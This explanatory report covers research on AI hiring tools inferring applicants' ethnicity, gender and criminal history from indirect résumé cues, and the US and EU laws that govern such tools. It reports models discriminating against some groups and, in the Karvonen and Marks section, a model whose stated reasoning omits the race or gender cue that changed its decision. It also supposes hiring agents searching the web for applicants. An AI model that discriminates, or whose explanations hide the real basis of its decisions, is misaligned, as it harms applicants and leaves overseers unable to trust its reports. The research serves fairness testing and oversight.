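Researchers have mostly tested this with ethnicity and gender. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) produced 100 résumés for real jobs in Singapore. They then made 4,000 more versions by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and a gender. None of the résumés gave a name. Models still identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. (An F1 score counts both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

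Gemini 3 Flash inferred ethnicity mainly from the languages listed. It identified ethnicity almost perfectly when languages were the only added line, but its score fell to 0.13 without them. Activities and hobbies revealed more about gender.

Deleting languages from a résumé may not hide an applicant's ethnic background from a language model. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing only English. The versions differed in a passage about community involvement and interests, which could suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. On average, the models identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69%, depending on the model.

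The results for faint cues are probably the better guide to how well models can infer most criminal records. A course taught only in prisons is an explicit sign of a conviction, but an employment gap is a weak one. The nine models were fairly small, so stronger ones may detect more.

Software that helps people write résumés can add its own cues. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, each paired with 40 German and Turkish names. They then removed the names, neutralized gendered job titles and trained a simple classifier on the remaining words.

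The classifier identified the gender of the original name 83% of the time for ChatGPT's résumés and 88% for Gemini's, compared with 50% for guessing. It did little better than guessing on ethnicity. One clue to gender was the word for "specialist", which the models tended to write as *Fachkraft* for women and *Fachmann* for men. The researchers trained the classifier specifically to detect gender, so its accuracy shows that the résumés contain this information but not that a hiring model would detect it.

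### Whether the cues change decisions

The 18 models in the Singapore study also treated the résumés differently. In one test, each model compared a résumé with the added lines to the same résumé without them, and could declare a tie. On average, the best-treated group's win rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than the worst-treated group's. Versions suggesting Chinese and Caucasian applicants generally did best, and those suggesting Malay and Indian applicants did worst.

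Some of the added lines might be relevant to a job. For example, a robotics club could suggest technical skill. But Tan and colleagues also tested four models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese-associated version won most often with all four models, although none of the job descriptions required a particular language.

Chen and Xiao found that when models scored résumés one at a time, any common gap between the minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100. When the models had to choose between two résumés and couldn't declare a tie, they mostly picked whichever came first, which made minority applicants appear to be selected only 39% as often as Anglo applicants. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent bias disappeared.

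A ban on ties can't explain the Singapore results, because that study allowed ties and presented each pair in both orders. The languages listed on the résumés may explain some of the difference, since the Sydney résumés all listed the same one. A tiny gap in scores can matter if an employer interviews only the top few of several hundred applicants. The Sydney study couldn't measure this effect well, because most of its models shortlisted everyone.

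In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added explicit signs of identity to 2,484 anonymized résumés. They made 12 versions of each, varying the names, honorifics, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men, depending on the model and the kind of recruiter it was told to act as.

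A smaller experiment with 300 of the résumés separated the name line (name, honorific and pronouns) from the descriptive words. When four models acted as an ordinary recruiter, a male name line raised three models' estimates by 1.2% to 1.5%. Male-coded descriptions raised all four models' estimates by 1.0% to 2.5%, so deleting names would have left part of the gap. The study shows that identity cues can change a model's output, but not that models infer hidden traits, because the résumés stated each applicant's gender.

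An employer can't assume that a new model will have the same biases as the last one. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 paired postings each and found that the direction of racial bias reversed across model generations.

### Whether models infer traits while deciding

The best evidence that language models respond to indirect signs of race comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks took anonymized résumés and added membership in an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white university, such as Emory. The models favored applicants from the historically Black colleges, even when told not to discriminate.

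That preference might have been about the colleges and not about race. To find out, the researchers looked at the models' internal activity:

1. They compared a model's activity on texts about people whose race was clear, and found the pattern that differed between Black and white people. These texts had nothing to do with the résumés.
2. As the model read each résumé, they shifted that pattern to the midpoint between the two groups.
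3. They checked whether the model still favored applicants from the historically Black colleges.

Gaps in interview rates had reached 7.6 percentage points in this test and a similar one that used names. The edit usually reduced them to less than 2.5 points. If the models had been reacting only to the colleges' academic reputations, the edit should have made little difference, because the pattern it removed was learned from other texts. So the models were probably inferring race and using it, although the pattern might also include things associated with race, such as social class.

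The models' explanations didn't reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either one. In the Singapore study, asking for a short explanation slightly increased the average gap between groups. An employer that looks for discrimination in a model's explanations can therefore miss it, just as an applicant can when she asks a manager why she wasn't hired.

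| Study | Can the trait be inferred? | Does the model infer it while deciding? | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Yes, ethnicity and gender | Not tested | Yes, but not necessarily because of an inference |
| Chen and Xiao | Yes, though much less often from faint cues | Not tested | No detectable effect |
| Leininger and colleagues | Gender yes, ethnicity barely, by a separate classifier | Not tested | Not tested |
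| Keita and colleagues | Gender was stated | Not tested | Yes, in salary estimates |
| Karvonen and Marks | Yes, race from a college | Probably | Yes |

### Tests with criminal records

Searches have found no résumé test that varies whether the applicant has a criminal record. The closest is *SocialStigmaQA*, by Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues (2023), which put 93 stigmatized conditions, including having a criminal record and being on parole, into short questions such as whether to hire a job candidate.

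Two older models gave answers unfavorable to the person 45% to 59% of the time. On questions where "no" was the unfavorable answer, one of them answered "no" to 22% of the questions that mentioned no stigma and 93% of those that mentioned one. These figures combine all the conditions, and a one-line question contains no other information about the person.

NYU's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* describes an experiment in which employment gaps for parental leave led early versions of Claude and ChatGPT to misclassify résumés. Models that penalize any gap would hurt people who have been in prison, even if they inferred nothing about prison.

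The warehouse could easily test the model directly by giving it four versions of the man's résumé: one without a gap, one with an unexplained gap, one with the gap and a community college course, and one with the gap and the prison course. A difference in results between the first two would measure the penalty for the gap. If the courses were otherwise equally good, a difference between the last two would measure the effect of the hint about prison.

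### Redaction and instructions

Employers can remove a fact before the model reads the application, which resembles a timing rule, or leave it in and instruct the model to ignore it, which resembles a use rule.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared these approaches on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Christian and Mazor varied the person's race and gender, then measured how far each answer was from the one the same model gave without that information. In the table, a distance of 1 means the odds of a "yes" changed by a factor of about 2.7.

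| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full text, then a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Only the redacted text, in a new conversation | 0 | 0 |

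The last row is zero because the other rows are measured against it. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the model would have given without the fact. An employer that cares only about equal rates might accept that, but one that wants the fact to have no effect should redact it and start a new conversation. A large change in the odds may still leave the decision the same if the model's probability was already close to 0 or 1.

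Instructions have worked better in some other tests. In a study described by the University of Washington (2024), ChatGPT ranked résumés lower when they listed disability-related honors, and written instructions reduced this bias for all but one of the disabilities tested. But Karvonen and Marks found that instructions that removed bias in simple tests failed when the tests included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture. An employer should therefore test an instruction with the full prompt it plans to use.

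Redaction only works on what the redactor recognizes. A program can easily delete the word "felony", but to remove a course that reveals time in prison, it has to be able to identify which providers teach in prisons. It can hide the man's employment gap by replacing his dates with the number of years he spent in each job. The warehouse would then not know whether his experience was recent, which may matter more for some jobs than for packing phones.

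Editing a model's internal activity, as Karvonen and Marks did, could keep the model from using hints of a criminal record that a redactor misses. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an employer using a commercial service usually doesn't have. Someone would also have to find the pattern of activity that represents criminal records and show that removing it doesn't damage the model's judgment of work experience.

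### Passing on only permitted facts

A stricter approach is to give the ranking system only information about what the job requires. For the warehouse, one model could read the man's application and fill in a short form with his years of warehouse work, any required licenses he holds and the shifts he can take. A second model, or a simple formula, would then rank applicants using only their forms.

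The extracting model still reads everything, so the form should have no space for comments. An entry such as "promising, despite his background" would pass on what the employer meant to hide. The fields should also be narrow, so that an entry such as "Completed a logistics course: yes" gives the man credit without naming the provider.

This turns the text back into columns, and the remaining fields can still act as proxies. Years of experience is an obvious one, because someone who has spent two of the past three years in prison will usually have less of it. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score structured profiles of freelancers and found that some of the largest penalties were for too little experience. On average, the model gave little weight to the gender and ethnicity suggested by names, but it weighed signs of skill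 differently for different groups. A form makes such weights easier to measure, but the employer still has to decide whether they are justified.

### Limits on web search

Redaction can fail if the model can look up the applicant. A hiring agent is a language model that can use tools, sometimes including web search. If it searches for the man's name, it may find a news report about the crash. Karvonen and Marks didn't study models that review applicants' social media, and there seem to be no published tests of how often hiring agents come across criminal records or what they do with them.

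An employer can withhold both the applicant's name and any search tool from the ranking model. This is safer than telling the model not to search, just as redacting a fact is safer than telling the model to ignore it. If an agent has to verify a license, the employer can restrict it to the licensing board's website and log every page it opens. Whether an agent's search counts as asking about a criminal record is a separate legal question.

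Managers are much harder to restrict this way. The warehouse manager will need the man's name to invite him in, and can then search for it online.

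## Laws on what automated systems may use

An employer in California may not have a hiring agent search the web for an applicant's convictions before making a conditional offer. Few other laws on automated hiring restrict the use of criminal records this directly. Illinois targets one proxy, and the European Union requires legal authority for any processing of conviction data. New York City and Colorado require employers to measure or explain what their tools do, without restricting the inputs.

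To compare them, suppose the warehouse buys a tool that ranks applicants. The tool receives conviction data from a screening company, each applicant's home postcode and the full text of their résumé. The woman with the eight-year-old theft conviction and the man who injured a cyclist both apply.

### California's timing rule for software

California's Fair Chance Act already made employers wait until after a conditional offer to look at criminal records. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) adds automated systems to the ways an employer might break that rule, alongside application forms, background checks and internet searches. The change, which took effect on October 1, 2025, covers software that helps a person decide as well as software that decides alone, so an employer can't avoid the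 rule by having a manager approve the software's ranking. An employer also can't avoid it by having a vendor look at the convictions and pass on only a score, because a company that evaluates conviction history for an employer counts as an employer too.

The rule forbids employers from asking about or considering a criminal history early in hiring, even if the applicant raises it first. The man's résumé never mentions a conviction, but it lists a course taught only in prisons. If a model infers from the course that he has been in prison and lowers his score for that reason, the warehouse would probably be in breach, even though nobody set the model up to look for criminal history.

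A penalty for his two-year employment gap is harder to challenge if the tool treats every gap the same way. The regulations restrict proxies, but define a proxy as something "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act", which mainly means traits such as race, sex and disability. He would probably have to show that penalizing gaps discriminates against a protected group.

The timing rule protects the applicant's own history, so it seems to let the warehouse train a model on past employees' convictions and then enter the same value for every new applicant, as Pope and Sydnor proposed. But some records can't be used at any stage, including sealed convictions and most arrests that didn't lead to a conviction.

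Employers must also keep the data from their automated systems for four years, including data used to customize a tool for a particular employer. Kleinberg and colleagues had called for this kind of record-keeping. The regulations don't require employers to test their tools for bias, but in a discrimination case a court may consider whether they did, how well they did it, and how they responded to the results.

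### Whether software can make an individualized assessment

The first draft, from May 2024, went further by stating that using an automated system alone "does not constitute an individualized assessment" (quoted in Ochs, Betts and Zagger, *California Civil Rights Department Unveils New Proposed Regulations on Employers’ Use of AI*, 2024). The California Civil Rights Department listed this among the draft's main changes in *Civil Rights Council Releases Proposed Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2024).

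The statement is missing from the final text, and the department's summary of the approved rules, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), doesn't mention individualized assessments. Neither document gives a reason. The council had written the draft using an outdated version of the section on criminal records and later had to switch to the current one, so the statement may have dropped out then.

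The final text makes a fully automated assessment difficult, though it doesn't expressly forbid one. The assessment must be "a reasoned, evidence-based determination" that weighs the Green factors for the particular job, and the employer must consider any evidence of rehabilitation the applicant sends.

A statistical model that subtracts 20 points for any criminal record clearly doesn't do this. It is less clear whether a language model does if it writes a page on each factor and revises it after reading the applicant's letters. The page wouldn't prove how the model decided, since Karvonen and Marks found that a model's stated reasoning can omit a trait that changed its decision.

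California also makes it easier to challenge a blanket policy. An applicant can usually establish a disparate impact with state or national conviction statistics, without the employer's data. If the warehouse's tool automatically rejected everyone with a theft conviction, however old, the policy would be presumed too broad under the regulations because it would cover convictions at least seven years old. This puts applicants in a much stronger position than they have had federally since the EEOC's retreat.

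### ZIP codes in Illinois

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover employers' use of AI from January 1, 2026. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL HB3773* (2024), employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, or use ZIP codes as a proxy for one, at any stage from recruitment to dismissal. Pearlman, Slowik and Young, in *Illinois the Latest State to Enact Legislation Regulating Employers’ Use of AI*, call Illinois one of the first states to ban that proxy expressly. The original bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3773* (2023), covered only race and the use of ZIP codes as a proxy for race when rejecting applicants.

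It isn't clear when an employer is using a ZIP code "as a proxy". Law360 describes the law as barring companies from using ZIP codes in résumé tools, but the law's wording is narrower. The warehouse could argue that it uses ZIP codes only to estimate whether people can arrive by 6 a.m.

A trained model is a harder case. If the developer removes criminal records from the data, the model may give weight to an applicant's ZIP code because records are more common in some areas than in others. Nobody chose the ZIP code to stand in for race, but the racial makeup of those areas may also differ greatly. This use may be legal if the law requires intent, but if correlation with race is enough, almost any use of ZIP codes could be illegal. The ban on discriminatory effects is therefore likely to matter more, because it applies regardless of what the developer intended or which input caused the effect.

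It also covers substitutes for ZIP codes that the ZIP-code rule misses, such as an applicant's street address, high school or distance to work.

### Conviction data in the European Union

American employers may generally use a conviction unless a law prohibits it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reverses this default. Article 10 allows organizations to process data about criminal convictions and offenses only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards. A warehouse that wanted to check applicants' records, for example, would need a law in its country that allows checks for that kind of job. An applicant's consent isn't enough unless national law makes it so.

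The same article lets only official authorities control a comprehensive register of convictions, so a private company couldn't build the kind of database that American screening companies search. The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 10 broadly, applying it to drivers' penalty points in a 2021 case from Latvia.

Article 9 separately bars organizations from processing "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the court held that information can fall into a special category if it reveals a sensitive trait indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. By that reasoning, a model that infers an applicant's ethnicity from the languages on a résumé may be processing sensitive data, even if nobody entered the applicant's ethnicity. The same could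 be true of a model that infers ethnicity from a postcode, although a postcode isn't a special category in itself.

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone when they seriously affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A warehouse manager who always interviews the top ten applicants on a list ranked by software may therefore not count as the person deciding whom to interview.

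### Using a sensitive trait to test for bias

An employer that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity can't easily tell whether its tool rejects one group more often. An exception in Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system process special categories of data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act normally classes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk.

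The provider must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, wouldn't work. It must also record why it needed the sensitive data, secure them, limit who can see them, keep them from other organizations, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The vendor of the warehouse's tool could use a test set labeled with applicants' ethnicity to compare each group's scores, while the tool ranked new applicants without those labels.

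The exception doesn't cover convictions, because the GDPR deals with them in a separate article and not as a special category. A vendor could therefore rely on the exception to test how its tool treats ethnic minorities, but would need authority under Article 10 of the GDPR to test how it treats people with records. A strict rule against processing convictions can also block the best method of neutralizing their influence, which is to keep them in the training data so that their weight doesn't shift onto proxies.

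The exception as enacted also covers only providers of high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. The same package would postpone the high-risk rules for hiring tools from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest.

California deals with the conflict by separating the data, so that someone else can count the results without the manager seeing the trait. Its regulations require employers to record applicants' race, sex and national origin, but any form that collects this information must be separate or detachable from the application, and employers may not use the answers to discriminate.

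### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgment. An independent auditor must have compared the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

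The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the warehouse's tool selects 30 of every 100 white applicants and 21 of every 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.70. Federal guidelines from 1978, which California has adopted, generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law sets no minimum, so the warehouse could publish the 0.70 and go on using the tool, though rejected applicants could use the ratio as evidence in a lawsuit.

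The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations of them, so it wouldn't reveal that the tool ranks people last if their résumés list prison courses. The city's Fair Chance Act forbids using convictions that early in hiring, but someone would have to discover the problem another way.

Employers also decide whether their own tools are covered. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, so it's unclear how many broke the law, but applicants could learn little from so few reports. States are now moving from audit mandates toward disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026).

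### Disclosure and human review in Colorado

Colorado passed a much more ambitious law in 2024, but it never took effect. Governor Polis signed its replacement on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). Davis Polk (2026) notes that the new act drops the 2024 law's duty of reasonable care and its requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programs.

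The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* names no forbidden input. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, and works as follows:

1. The employer tells applicants that it uses an automated tool. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language.
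3. The applicant may ask which types of personal data the tool used and where they came from.
4. The applicant may correct factual errors and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where that is "commercially reasonable".

If the warehouse rejects the woman, she could learn that its tool used conviction data, but the act doesn't entitle her to know how many points she lost for the theft. If the screening company has put a stranger's burglary in her file, she can have that corrected, but not the score itself, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction.

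The human reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and must not simply defer to the tool. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the rules the attorney general adopted on November 19 forbid AI from assisting in this review and give the employer 45 days to finish it. The warehouse will probably have filled the job by the end of that period.

Under the same rules, Colorado presumes that an applicant's score influenced the decision if the manager saw it beforehand. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the manager had the time, expertise and authority to review other substantial information independently. Examples of managers disagreeing with the tool also help. The employer has no such defense if the manager hired the top-ranked applicant without looking at anything else.

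A tool that only summarizes applications for a person to read is exempt. But a statement in the summary that an applicant "appears to have been in prison" is an inference, and the exemption may not apply if that inference influences the decision.

California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day, cover fewer tools. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only when the software decides without meaningful human involvement. If a manager properly reviewed each ranked application, the warehouse would fall outside those rules but not necessarily outside Colorado's.

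Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new act, and employers usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this policy is too vague for businesses to rely on. Applicants can still sue under the state's existing discrimination law, and both the employer and the tool's developer may be liable.

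### Accuracy rules and lawsuits over hiring tools

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates the conviction data before they reach the ranking tool. A screening company must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. An employer needs the applicant's permission to get a report and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. If the report lowers the woman's rank and the warehouse is going to reject her as a result, it must send her the copy first, even if no manager read the report. This helps her if the record is wrong, but not if the tool weighs an accurate conviction too heavily.

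It is less certain whether a vendor's score is itself a consumer report. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2024 guidance that some scores about workers are, but it withdrew the guidance in May 2025. Job applicants made a similar argument in a January 2026 lawsuit against the hiring-software company Eightfold AI. If courts accept the argument, applicants could see and dispute information they now seldom know exists.

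The best-known case, *Mobley v. Workday*, is a discrimination suit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleges that more than 100 employers using Workday's software rejected him, in one case less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates. If the agency theory succeeds, applicants won't have to prove the same flaw separately against every employer that bought the tool.

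### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so employers still have to follow these laws unless Congress or a court intervenes.

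A federal court temporarily blocked Colorado's 2024 law on April 27, 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI sued and the Justice Department filed a complaint, according to KPA, a workplace-compliance company. KPA says the replacement act made that dispute largely moot, while Staney writes that enforcement is still on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. The court issued its order before the legislature passed the new act, so employers would take a risk by relying on the order after January 1.

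California's rule on criminal records may be harder to challenge as an AI law, because it restricts a manager using a search engine in the same way it restricts an automated system.

### One ranking tool under each law

The table shows how the warehouse could use its tool before it makes anyone an offer. The table leaves out exceptions for jobs where another law requires a criminal record check.

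| Place | Conviction data | Postcode | Résumé text | What else the employer or vendor must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Forbidden | Allowed unless it discriminates | Allowed, but not to consider criminal history | Keep the tool's data for four years |
| Illinois | Forbidden until around the interview, then limited | Forbidden as a proxy for a protected class | Allowed unless the effect is discriminatory | Notify applicants that it uses AI |
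| European Union | Forbidden unless EU or national law authorizes it | Allowed with a legal basis | Allowed with a legal basis, with strict limits on sensitive traits | Provide safeguards if the score effectively decides |
| New York City | Forbidden | Allowed unless it discriminates | Allowed, but not to consider criminal history | Publish a yearly bias audit and notify candidates |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Not restricted by the new act, but the application can't ask | Allowed unless it discriminates | Allowed unless it discriminates | Explain rejections and offer correction and human review |

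A company with warehouses in all five places could start with a hiring system that receives neither convictions nor postcodes and ranks applicants on job-related facts from a short form. The company would still have to test the results by race and sex in New York City, explain rejections in Colorado, and check in each EU country whether it may collect the data needed for a similar test.

The laws differ more once the warehouse makes the woman an offer. In California, someone must weigh her theft against the duties of the job before withdrawing the offer. Colorado's new act would let the tool reject her for the theft if the warehouse explained the tool's role and no other law protected her.
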